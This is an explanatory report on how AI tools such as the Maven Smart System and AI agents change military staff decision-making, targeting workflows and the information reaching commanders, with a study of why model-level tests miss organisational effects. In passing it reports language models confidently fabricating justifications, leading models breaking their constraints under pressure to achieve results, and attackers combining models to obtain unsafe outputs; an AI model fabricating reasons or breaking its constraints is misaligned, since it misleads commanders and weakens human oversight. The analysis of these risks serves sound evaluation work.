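# How Reliance on AI Changes Military Staffs and Command Decisions

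## How does a military staff reach decisions, and where has AI entered?

Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment that make it possible. The commander of a large force cannot do this alone and relies on a staff of officers and specialists who gather information, prepare options and turn the commander's decisions into orders. Western armies divide the staff into numbered sections, such as 2 for intelligence, 3 for operations and 4 for supply. The staff has no authority of its own, so a staff officer who wants a brigade to move needs an order from the commander or the commander's delegate.

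Since 2017 the US armed forces have been putting AI into this work, first to search drone video and later to display the battlefield, draft documents and gather information from many databases. Most of these products are decision support systems, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision that a human formally takes. Much of what determines a military decision happens in the staff before anyone formally takes it.

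### One decision, from mission to orders

Suppose a division's higher headquarters, the corps, orders it to seize two river crossings by dawn on Thursday so that another division can pass through. In the US Army, the division's staff would follow a procedure called the military decision-making process. NATO and most Western armies use a similar one.

The staff first divides up the available time. As a rule of thumb, a headquarters keeps a third for itself and leaves the rest for its subordinates to make their own plans. The staff then begins mission analysis. The intelligence section works out what the ground, the weather and the enemy allow: where the banks will take bridging equipment, which enemy battalion covers them, and how soon its reserve could arrive. The operations section searches the corps order for tasks, including unstated ones. To hold a crossing, for example, the division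 must first clear the hill that overlooks it. Logisticians count fuel, ammunition and bridge sections. At the end, the commander approves a restated mission and issues an intent, which sets out what the operation should achieve and why. The commander also lists the few pieces of information he or she most needs, such as word that the enemy reserve has started to move, and the staff uses this list to decide when to wake him or her.

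The planners now draft courses of action, which are different ways of doing the job, such as crossing at both sites at once or feinting in the north and sending everything across in the south. They wargame each one, often around a map, with an intelligence officer playing the enemy and trying to defeat the plan. They play out a reaction and a counter-move for every move, and someone records where the plan failed. Next they compare the options, commonly in a table that scores each against criteria such as speed, casualties and risk to supply. The commander picks one, changes it or sends the planners back. Finally the staff writes the order. Under the doctrine of mission command, commanders state their intent and let subordinates choose how to fulfil it, so the order gives the brigades their task and its purpose and leaves much of the method to them.

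In practice, headquarters skip steps when they are short of time, and an experienced commander may have a favourite option before the staff has drafted any. The staff's work also continues after the order goes out. Units send in situation reports, which officers use to update the common operating picture, the shared display of friendly, enemy and neutral forces that a headquarters works from.

At every step people discard information, and much of a staff's skill is knowing what to leave out. The staff condenses hundreds of reports into an intelligence estimate of a few pages, then condenses the estimate into a briefing, and the commander acts on a few points from the briefing.

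The process is also slow, and much of the delay is clerical. In *Beyond Targeting*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined two examples: supplying ammunition to Army artillery and missile units, and planning a joint force's daily air sorties, which still follows a decades-old 72-hour timetable. CSET argues that decision support software could bring both of them gains as large as one Army corps achieved in targeting, where 20 people did work that had once taken 2,000. It found that the main obstacle was access to data, and that software development was a lesser one. Much of the data the software would need is held by individual units, in slides or in spreadsheets that no other unit uses.

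### The targeting cycle

Alongside the plan for the crossing, the division and the air forces above it run a targeting cycle, which goes from finding and identifying a target, through approval and strike, to assessing the result. Suppose an air-defence radar on the far bank threatens the helicopters.

The cycle starts with the commander's guidance, which here is to put the enemy's air defences near the river out of action by Wednesday night. Analysts then look for suitable targets, find the radar, identify and locate it, and nominate it for a strike. Other people check whether the intelligence is sound and recent, whether the site is a lawful target, and whether it is near anything on the no-strike list, such as a clinic. Specialists choose a weapon and estimate the damage to the radar and to any civilians close by. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves the strike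 and assigns a unit to it. The crew plans and flies the mission. Afterwards, analysts study new images to judge whether the radar is out of action, which is often harder than it sounds, and whether to strike again.

That process is called deliberate targeting, and it is used for targets that stay put. A missile launcher that drives out of a barn gives the staff only minutes to act. For such cases US doctrine has a compressed sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) in which a few people in one room go through the same questions.

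### Three kinds of tool

Recognition and data-fusion systems are used mainly at the start of both processes, for work that people used to do by watching screens and moving pins on a map. A computer-vision model takes a frame of drone video or a satellite image and marks what it detects with a labelled box, such as "truck" or "launcher". Fusion software links that detection to a radio intercept from the same place, or to the previous day's track, and plots the result on a map. The mistakes these tools make are fairly easy to picture, such as missing a launcher or labelling a bus as one.

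With a language-model assistant, an officer types a question or loads documents, and a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, returns a summary, a draft annex or a list of things the enemy might do. Nearly every step of staff work ends in a document, so officers can use these assistants throughout. Their errors are harder to catch. In a separate review of military decision support, CSET warned that language models can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications for it, which may make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation.

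An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own sources and tools. An officer might tell one to watch for signs that the enemy reserve is moving. The agent then chooses which databases to query, how often to query them, and what to report. A person checking the report can see what the agent found but may not know which sources it never opened.

### The Maven Smart System

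American headquarters now have all three kinds in one product, the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. The most useful public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pieced together from official demonstrations, press reports, a book and unpublished Palantir documents.

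An operator sees a map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in drone or satellite feeds with yellow boxes, and people review and validate the labels. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, looks at a ranked list of aircraft or other weapons that could reach it, compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all within the program. Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, had a version that drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen a good deal. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the feeds include troop records, logistics and the state of supply chains as well as imagery and intercepts.

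The language-model functions came later. They let users ask questions about documents they upload, build assistants for particular jobs, and work through the rules on what intelligence the United States may share with each ally. Anthropic's Claude was the underlying model until the company and the Pentagon had a dispute over terms of use in 2026. DefenseScoop, a trade news site, reported that officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

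Estimates of how many people use Maven vary by source and date. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In May, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told Congress it was "over 50 thousand" in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026). He also claimed a four-fold increase in users, which is hard to reconcile with Mazol's January number unless it refers to a narrower group. CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 users for the spring by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that users double every six months. The official numbers are a better guide, but they don't show how often people log in. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) does report use over a fixed period, with some 5,500 Marines using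 the system in the month before an August training summit.

Even so, the use of AI is clearly spreading. By March 2026, every combatant command (the joint headquarters that run American operations around the world) was using Maven. That month, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, which gives it a stable line in the budget, in a memo reported in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). US forces were by then using Maven to pick and strike targets in Iran. On 1 October, the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon, including the reserves.

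Maven has also moved well beyond targets. Stanley told a conference in September that the department was finding uses for it in logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting, and that the Iran war had exposed a need for a better view of the munitions inventory, as ExecutiveGov relayed from a Defense One report. His testimony in May described links to the databases that track air cargo and the evacuation of patients. Supply officers have their own reasons to want this. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes much of what the forces consume, waits between two and five years for some weapon parts, its chief information officer said at the event covered in MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*, and it hopes to predict shortages early enough to order in time. (He spoke of data being "SI-ready": the administration has adopted "super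 intelligence" as its term for AI, and the abbreviation now appears in official speech.)

The best account of Maven in ordinary staff work comes from US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands. During the Iran campaign, it placed data scientists alongside its operations officers, and Vincent (2026) interviewed the official in charge for *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* summarises the official's claims that the command built about 33 small applications in the first two weeks, all running in Maven, and that about half remain in use. One condensed State Department cables that might affect basing or overflight. Another summarised the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four to five people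 hours. Central Command's commander could see Transportation Command's data on a dashboard through a shared link, without slides or email. All of this rests on one official's word, and neither the number of applications nor the hours saved has been independently verified.

Stanley has given varying counts of what Maven replaced, citing "eight or nine systems" in March, eight disconnected screens in May, and "six, eight, ten" systems in September. Officials have named a few. In Europe, a platform built on Maven replaced the command's older common operating picture. The Army expects Maven to automate tasks that soldiers used to perform in the Command Post Computing Environment, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*. The Marines have replaced their manual procedure for situation reports with a Maven application. This change matters because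 situation reports are a headquarters' basic source of information about its own troops.

The Pentagon wants Maven at the centre of a larger scheme, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which would link the sensors, headquarters and weapons of every service and of close allies. The scheme is still some way from complete. CSIS cites an April 2025 finding by Congress's auditors that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide it and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals.

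### GenAI.mil and the Agent Network

The department uses Maven for operations and GenAI.mil for everything else. It opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models, in December 2025, beginning with Google's Gemini on unclassified networks. ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). People use the portal to search regulations, draft papers and build their own simple agents.

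Use of the portal has grown quickly, though the counts are loose. In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI every day, up from 80,000 AI users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, gave a more careful figure at about the same time: over 1.6 million people had used the portal in its first six months. Michael's figure for daily use is therefore probably too high. In September an official claimed more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026). Training has lagged behind use. When Stanley testified in May, the portal had 1.2 million users and the department had trained a little over 30,000 people, or about one for every forty users.

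Some of the resulting agents are clearly useful, if their makers' figures are accurate. An Army captain who leads a task force on generative AI told a November conference that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another tool cut the time for a spot report, the short message that announces an event, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reported both figures, which come from the team itself.

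The Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched on 25 June 2026, brings AI agents into operational headquarters. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department states that the network does not select or strike targets. Its partners are the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe, and Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, supply the technology. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reported that the network will begin with military decision-making and "predictive targeting", and will later offer agents over a common network so that units need not build their own. In the river-crossing example, this software would be used in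 the middle of the process, where planners used to decide which options were worth a commander's time.

The announcement mostly described future plans. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* cites a defence intelligence security official not directly involved in the programme, who described great enthusiasm for home-made agents. But the official also said that tracking each agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

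### NATO, Ukraine and China

NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025 for the headquarters that commands alliance operations, so a European officer there may work from much the same screen as an American one. Ukraine's Delta system, by contrast, began among volunteers. It puts drone video, sensor data and sightings by front-line units on a shared map, and its developers have been able to revise it during the war. Chinese military writers have for years described a coming "intelligentised" warfare in which AI supports command, but outsiders know far less about what Chinese headquarters actually use. A Chinese commander shares authority with a political commissar and a party committee, so the same software would be used within a different decision-making structure.

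### What a systemic effect is

In the earlier example of the division at the river, a captain in the intelligence section reads some sixty reports from patrols and sensors every night and writes one page for the morning briefing. The division then installs a tool that writes the page. The specification requires a faithful summary in which a reader can trace every statement to a report. The tool meets this requirement, and testers confirm it. For a week the captain checks the page against the reports and finds nothing wrong. By the third week, the captain and everybody else read only the page.

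Something has now changed that the testers could not have found in the software. An outpost that has gone quiet sends no report, so there is nothing to summarise, and the one person who would have noticed the silence has stopped looking. When the commander asks why the page lists the southern bank as firm, the captain does not know and has to find out.

This is a systemic effect, meaning a change in how an organisation works or fails that comes from reliance on a tool and that nobody can see by examining the tool alone. CSET's review lists a similar effect among its "organizational biases", the danger that an organisation relies on decision support because it seems easy to use and then decides hastily or with too few people. Systemic effects need not be harmful. If the captain spends the time saved questioning patrol leaders in person, the division may end up knowing more about the southern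 bank than it did before, with the same software.

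## Why can tests of a model miss its effects on a headquarters?

The testers who passed the division's summary tool used model-level evaluation, which tests an AI model's outputs on chosen inputs, apart from the people and procedures that will use those outputs. These tests are easy to repeat and catch many errors, including invented facts and mislabelled vehicles. But repeating them would never have shown the testers that the captain stopped reading the reports. As a tool takes over more of the staff's work, more can change in the parts of the headquarters that these tests leave out.

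### The model, the agent and the headquarters

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) describes three levels, each contained in the next. The model interprets text or images and selects actions. The agent is the model plus its memory, its tools and the control loop that feeds each result into the next step. The deployed system includes the agents, the people who operate them and the organisation they all work in.

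To test a model by itself, a tester chooses inputs and judges the outputs. Developers rely on these samples because they cannot yet predict a large model's behaviour from its internal workings, and people discover some abilities and faults only after release.

A tester has to judge all the steps an agent takes, including which databases it opens, in what order, what it stores in memory and when it stops searching. One early step can affect all the later ones. If the agent begins with an out-of-date table of bridge sections, its next six queries may be sensible but concern equipment the division no longer has. A grader who sees only the final answer will miss this, and so will anyone who tests the model on single questions. Even when a test covers every step, the tester normally supplies the task and some sample data, and nobody's plan depends on the result.

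Only by observing the system in use can researchers learn whether anyone checks its answers, whom staff call when an answer looks odd, and what happens to the people who used to work out the answers. This requires a working staff and a good deal of time. The captain in the example still checked everything in the first week, so a two-day trial would have missed the later change. Long trials with a working staff are expensive, and a modest effect is hard to tell from chance because headquarters differ from one another and from shift to shift.

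Often there is also no known right answer to test a model against. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) makes this point about advice on whether to go to war. When a cipher fails, the enemy reads the message and acts on it. But when an AI system misreads troop movements and a government strikes first, nobody can establish what the troops would have done. Staff work involves both kinds of problem. Staff can check whether a track will carry a truck, but they never learn how a course of action the commander rejected would have gone.

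Müller and colleagues also collect cases in which a component worked but people used it badly. In one case, senior American officials discussed a coming operation in Yemen in a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and added a journalist by mistake because one official's phone had stored a wrong number. The encryption worked throughout, so no test of it would have caught the problem.

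### Who decides, who talks to whom, who knows what

Describing how a headquarters has changed requires terms that don't depend on its software. *Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006) provides them. It separates command, which sets intent, roles and limits, from control, which keeps the operation within those limits and adjusts it as conditions change. It then describes any approach to command and control along three dimensions: the allocation of decision rights (who may decide what, formally or in practice), the patterns of interaction (who communicates with whom, and how) and the distribution of information (who knows what). An army that keeps every decision with the general and passes all reports up one channel is at the opposite corner of this space from a force whose units decide for themselves and share what they know.

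Alberts and Hayes treat choosing an approach as one of the functions of command, so somebody decides how the headquarters will work. Richard and colleagues argue that an AI agent shifts all three dimensions of that approach at once, often without anyone deciding that it should.

For example, suppose a major in the division's planning cell needs to know whether a farm track to the southern crossing will carry bridging trucks. She writes a request for information. A captain logs these requests, ranks them and turns some down, because the division's patrols and drone hours are limited. He sends this one to the engineer battalion. An engineer lieutenant calls the major and says that the track is fine, but that he has doubts about a culvert near the village, which she hadn't asked about. Meanwhile, the supply officer, who reads the log every morning, notices that the planners have started asking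 about the south and moves some fuel that way.

The division then gives the cell an AI agent. The agent compares the draft plan with the available data, finds that the track's load rating is missing, queries the engineers' database and returns a figure in under a minute.

| | Before the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The captain ranks the questions, refuses some and picks the source. | The agent orders the queries and picks the sources. The captain can overrule it but sees the queries afterwards, if at all. |
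| Who talks to whom | The major, the captain and the lieutenant speak to one another. | The major reads the agent's answer. The lieutenant updates a database. |
| Who knows what | The log tells the whole staff what the planners don't know. The major hears about the culvert. | The major has many more answers, sooner. The agent's memory holds the questions. The culvert reaches her only if somebody has entered it. |

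The agent may be right about the track, and using it helps the division. The cell can ask fifty questions a night instead of ten, the lieutenant gets some sleep, and the next shift has the answers. Whether the division is better off overall depends on how often a problem such as a doubtful culvert comes up only in conversation.

The organisation chart hasn't changed, and the captain still has the title and the formal right to refuse a request. But whoever picks the sources determines what information the commander can reason from, so Richard and colleagues count picking sources as a decision right.

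Suppose the neighbouring division installs the same agent, built on the same model, but requires the captain to approve the list of queries every hour and post it where the whole staff can read it. The captain still makes his decision, the supply officer still sees what the planners are worried about, and only the lieutenant's telephone call disappears. Any test of the model would give both divisions the same score, even though their headquarters now work differently.

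### What 240 testing practices take for granted

When the Pentagon launched the Agent Network, it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues ask what such testing could establish. They start from the assurance case, a structured argument that a system is fit for a stated use. The argument needs a claim, test evidence, and a reason to think that the evidence supports the claim. They conclude that this reason is the weak part when the system is an agent.

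The study reviewed 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO military bodies. It extracted 240 distinct practices (methods, metrics, protocols and documented requirements) and examined what each one assumes about the system being tested. It also included interviews with a dozen people who work in testing, procurement, AI evaluation and military AI policy. The study lists eight assumptions in four groups, which it calls specifiability, stability, composability and supervisability.

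Specifiability is whether testers can describe the system in advance. They assume that its behaviour falls into classes that can each be judged from a sample, that they know what inputs it will receive, and that its connected databases and tools stay the same. An agent that works out its own actions and looks for its own sources breaks all these assumptions. In the paper's example, a system recommends moving units around. One recommendation shifts a maintenance unit between support areas. Another removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both reassign a single unit, so a tester who sorts recommendations by type might sample only the harmless one and approve both.

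A test result is stable if it still holds later. Testers assume that repeated trials are independent draws from a steady process, that evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change to the system, and that the system's objective stays fixed. But an agent's steps depend on one another, so small early differences can grow, and two staffs who give the same planning agent the same problem may get different plans. Memory can also change an agent's behavior more slowly. In another of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains the shared picture for a group of warships and gives each new watch its earlier observations mixed with its own inferences, without marking which is which. After a while it may behave differently from the system that passed the test, but no rule calls for a new test because the version number hasn't changed. The agent's objective can shift too. If it reorders a commander's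 priorities, the staff can't tell from the output alone whether it has responded to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent.

Composability assumes that how a component behaves alone is a good guide to how it will behave alongside others. Suppose three AI agents prepare the supply plan, the strike plan and the reconnaissance plan. Each plan may be sound on its own, but each may put the troops in a different place. Officers used to discover such clashes by talking to one another while they worked.

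The remaining assumption, supervisability, is that a human operator can step in. To do so, the operator needs an accurate idea of what the system is doing, the authority to stop it and enough time to act. The paper explains why this assumption is less likely to hold for agents but leaves the problem to later work, because solving it depends on experiments with people.

Experiments outside the military also suggest that testing a model by itself can miss effects of the system it is used in. In one, by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), an attacker who combined two models got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for either model alone. A division staff is very different from an attacker who deliberately combines models, but the result shows that a system can be unsafe even when each model in it tests as safe. Other studies found that the choice of framework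 for connecting several agents affected performance about as much as the choice of model.

The study has less evidence behind it than readers may infer from the number 240. Richard and colleagues inferred the strain on each assumption from descriptions of agents and test methods, without any empirical testing. They found their interviewees through personal connections. They worked from public documents, so a classified programme may already have solved some of these problems. Formal frameworks also leave out much of what experienced testers do.

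Parts of the paper's diagnosis still hold almost by definition. For example, if an agent picks its sources while it runs, nobody can list them when designing the test. The paper has no data on how often this leads a real headquarters to a bad plan. It argues, however, that narrower claims can still be defended if they are backed by continued testing in service.

### USS Vincennes

One well-documented case of a reliable system in a struggling organisation long predates AI agents. On 3 July 1988, during a gunfight with Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai with about 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a powerful radar to displays and missiles. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran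 Air Flight 655* (1988) mostly supports the usual short account, that the crew was wrong and the computer was right, with some complications.

The ship's data tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily from take-off to 13,500 feet, inside a civil air corridor, at no more than about 385 knots. Over the same few minutes, crew members reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them and gaining speed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, found that Aegis "functioned as designed". He added that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

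The F-14 identification began when an operator, early in the flight, read a transponder code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner wasn't sending that code, and the main system never recorded it for this aircraft. The operator had read it on a separate indicator, which he had pointed at the airfield. Military aircraft also used the airfield, and the indicator didn't follow the airliner automatically as it flew away, so he may have picked up a different aircraft. He announced an F-14, and somebody attached that label to the airliner's track on the large screens in front of the captain.

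The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. Those large screens could not show altitude as it changed. It appeared on a small readout at each console, and the petty officer who called out that the aircraft was descending would have seen on his that it was climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist who joined the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he had decided the aircraft was attacking, he may have unconsciously rejected the figures that didn't fit. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking his own readout. The captain was busy with the boats and did not normally use his.

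The crew may also have mistaken another aircraft's data for the airliner's. The airliner's track number had changed from 4474 to 4131 early in the flight. About two minutes before the launch, an operator called up the old number, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The ship afterwards reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots. The similar speeds are some evidence of a mix-up, but the other aircraft was at 11,900 feet, so a mix-up wouldn't explain the altitude of 7,800 feet in the same report.

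A change in seating bears most directly on the three dimensions. For the Gulf deployment, the captain had moved his best air-defence officer to the place beside him and put a less experienced officer in the old job. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought this had in effect removed a double check on the reports from the consoles. The software had not changed, but the best officer now advised the captain instead of checking the operators, so he repeated mistakes of theirs that he used to catch.

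Official accounts differ on how much this mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably wasn't decisive, since an unidentified aircraft was closing on the ship, wasn't answering warnings and left the captain almost no time. The frigate USS Sides tracked the same aircraft. Two of the frigate's crew recalled thinking it was a pilgrim flight, and their captain judged that it was not a threat. But the Sides was 18 miles away and the aircraft was not flying towards it, so the two ships' situations were only loosely comparable.

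The radar and its tracking software would have passed a test. A trial with people at the consoles might have revealed the problem with the altitude display, which Crowe recommended changing. The loss of the double check could have shown up only in a trial with the same team in the same seats, under similar pressure. Even a trial of the whole headquarters might have missed it. The adviser had trained and exercised in the new arrangement, and Crist accepted that the drills had given the captain no reason to expect trouble.

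This is only one disaster, the American armed forces investigated it themselves, and Aegis was not an AI agent. The case shows that an organisation can hold a wrong belief while the system it uses contains the correct data, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

*Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation* (Vuletić, 2026) gives a general explanation of why tests can miss these effects. It defines systemic risk as arising from interdependence, tight coupling and disproportionate interactions between parts, rather than from the failure of one part. (Systemic risk is a narrower idea than a systemic effect, which can also be a gain.) The paper draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in the 1980s that accidents in tightly connected systems are a normal product of the way their parts interact. In Vuletić's example, a data-fusion system classifies an unclear signal as hostile movement.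 The classification appears on shared displays, and officers at several levels start to reason from it before anyone has considered another reading. The F-14 label on the Vincennes had much the same effect, though it came from a person rather than software.

He expects AI to make such chains more likely by moving practical control towards whoever or whatever filters the information, cutting the time for judgement, tying separate activities more closely together, and making it harder to say who was responsible. He draws these propositions from theory and offers no data. These effects are reasonable to look for, but none is inevitable. For example, software that compared what the crew said with what the radar measured could have flagged the contradiction over altitude within seconds.

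### Can one generalise about "AI"?

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, would distrust much of this reasoning. They review the systems that people group together as military AI, including image recognition, target nomination, autonomous weapons, drone swarms, logistics and office work, and argue that criticisms of one type don't always apply to another. They want debates to name the specific system and avoid the word "AI" where possible.

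They have a point, and it narrows the argument considerably. A computer-vision model that draws boxes on drone images retains no memory of earlier work, opens no databases and delegates no tasks, so most of the eight assumptions hold reasonably well for it. Richard and colleagues evidently agree, because they exclude rule-based systems, older machine learning and chatbots without retained context from their analysis. Their findings are about agents, and citing them against an image detector misuses them. Likewise, the Vincennes incident is poor evidence about language models.

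But Wood and colleagues also say that they left out how a system works in its context for reasons of length, and that this context usually matters far more than the system itself to whether a use is permissible. Systemic effects arise in that context. A simple detector changes who decides what counts as a target if analysts stop looking at the parts of an image where no box appears, while a sophisticated agent may change almost nothing if one officer uses it to tidy up his slides. So a precise claim has to include the procedure as well as the software, for example an agent that sends a planning cell's queries without anyone's approval. This is harder with Maven because it contains all of these tools, and an officer who looks at a symbol on the map may not know which of them put it there.

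### Would a better model solve the problem?

A more accurate model would solve some of these problems, because many of them begin with a mistake and it would make fewer. It would pass on fewer false statements, produce fewer plans that contradict one another and misread the commander's intent less often. It might label its inferences as inferences, and a very good agent might ask about culverts. An officer who has spent an evening correcting a poor summary would be right to blame the summary for most of the trouble.

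However, Richard and colleagues cite tests in which newer models were not reliably safer than older ones, and in which many leading models broke their constraints when testers pressured them to achieve a result.

People may also check a model less carefully as it becomes more accurate. Citing earlier research, Richard and colleagues report that operators pay less attention to a system as it becomes more reliable and are less prepared to step in when it fails. Vuletić expects a good record to encourage people to defer to a system when time is short. As a hypothetical example, suppose one summary in twenty contains a serious error and the captain catches four errors out of five. One summary in a hundred then misleads the commander. The division installs a better model, which makes a serious error in one summary out of fifty, but the captain relaxes and catches only one error in ten. Nearly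 two summaries in a hundred now mislead the commander, even though the new model makes fewer than half as many errors.

The share of bad summaries that get through is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that people miss. A better model helps if the error rate falls by a larger factor than the share of missed errors rises. In the example, the error rate fell by a factor of 2.5 but the share of missed errors rose by a factor of 4.5, so more bad summaries got through. The share of missed errors cannot exceed 100 percent, however, so a large enough fall in the error rate will outweigh any rise in missed errors. If the next model errs once in five hundred summaries, fewer bad summaries will reach the commander than at the start, even if nobody checks any of them. For frequent, routine products whose errors do limited harm, a more accurate model may therefore be enough.

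A good test result is less reassuring where a single error can be disastrous, or where the staff has to carry on without the tool. Some of the changes in the planning cell don't depend on errors. Even if the agent is always right, the supply officer won't learn from the log that the plan is shifting south. Other changes may grow because the tool is good. A commander will sensibly give a reliable agent more to do and may assign fewer officers to the work it has taken over. When the agent fails, the failure then affects more work, and fewer officers know how to do that work themselves.

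A headquarters can't easily tell from its own records whether its AI system is becoming more reliable or its officers are falling into a habit of approval. The obvious measure, how often officers accept a recommendation, rises in both cases, as Richard and colleagues point out.

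## How does AI change the information that reaches a commander?

An officer who approves a recommendation usually sees only the last and shortest version of the evidence behind it. James March and Herbert Simon explained how this happens in any large organisation in their 1958 book *Organizations*. Someone draws a conclusion from the evidence and passes on only the conclusion. March and Simon called this uncertainty absorption, because that person's doubts are not passed on and the next reader receives something that looks like a fact.

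They argued that this makes the reader rely on what he or she knows of the sender, because the conclusion is hard to check, and that it gives the sender more influence, because everyone further along reasons from the sender's version. No headquarters can do without uncertainty absorption. A commander has no time to read sixty patrol reports, so the captain who condenses them into one page has to decide which doubts to leave out. When software does part of this work, doubts can disappear earlier and at more points, sometimes before any officer has seen the evidence.

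### From a drone image to a briefing

Two nights before a division is due to seize its river crossings, the commander wants to know whether the enemy's tank reserve has moved to the southern crossing. A report on this is collected, classified, combined with other information, ranked and summarized before it reaches the commander.

The first step is collection, which includes deciding where to point the sensors. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) until November 2025, told Congress in *Testimony of VADM Frank D Whitworth* that the agency, which tasks satellites and analyses their images, had built AI-generated data into its tasking. The record of where nobody looked can get lost at this step, so that a valley without enemy symbols looks the same on the map whether a drone searched it for three hours or never went there.

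AI also helps select which images a person will see. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, said in June 2026 that an analyst there starts by running computer vision over an image, and that the computer already helps to show "which images to look at" (MeriTalk, *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*). Brett Markham, NGA's deputy director, said in *Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham* (2026) that tools for detecting changes, extracting features and recognising patterns do about 30 per cent of basic analytic work. He also said combatant commands report that NGA's Maven tools have in some cases cut the time it takes to detect an object of interest by as much as 80 per cent. These are the agency's own figures, and Markham gave none for what the tools miss.

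Suppose a drone films four vehicles under a net near the southern crossing. A recognition model gives "tank" a score of 0.55, "self-propelled gun" 0.30 and "truck" 0.15. The program displays only the top label, and only if its score exceeds 0.5, so the operator sees a box marked "tank" and none of the alternatives. The second alternative matters because guns would probably belong to a battery that has been there for weeks, and the commander could learn nothing about the reserve from them. With a threshold of 0.6, the operator would have seen no box and might not have looked at the image at all. Whoever set the threshold, perhaps a contractor months earlier who knew nothing about this crossing, decided when an uncertain score would appear as a definite label. Even an officer who can see the score may misread it, since 0.55 doesn't mean a 55 per cent chance unless someone has checked the model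 against similar images.

Fusion software then links the detection to a radio intercept from the same area and puts one symbol on the map, "tank company, reserve". The link is itself a guess, since the intercept is six hours older than the image and may come from a different unit, but the symbol shows a single position and time. If the software doesn't keep the two records attached, an officer can't tell what the symbol is based on. The symbol may also reach other systems, since detections from NGA's imagery tools go into "multiple other platforms", according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

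Keeping the origin attached to information is technically ordinary. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) recently asked companies for software that would detect changes to its maps of the world and give each change's location, date, source, extent and confidence score, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Seeks AI-Powered Tech for Global GEOINT Change Detection*. Those maps describe roads and terrain, which are easier to track than enemy tanks, but the same fields would suit both.

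The intelligence section now has several hundred items, and a program ranks them. A busy staff won't reach the items at the bottom, even though nobody has deleted them. The ranking depends on what the program can score, such as how recent an item is or how many sensors agree on it. A patrol leader's impression that the villagers have become nervous may matter more than either of these, but the program can't score it.

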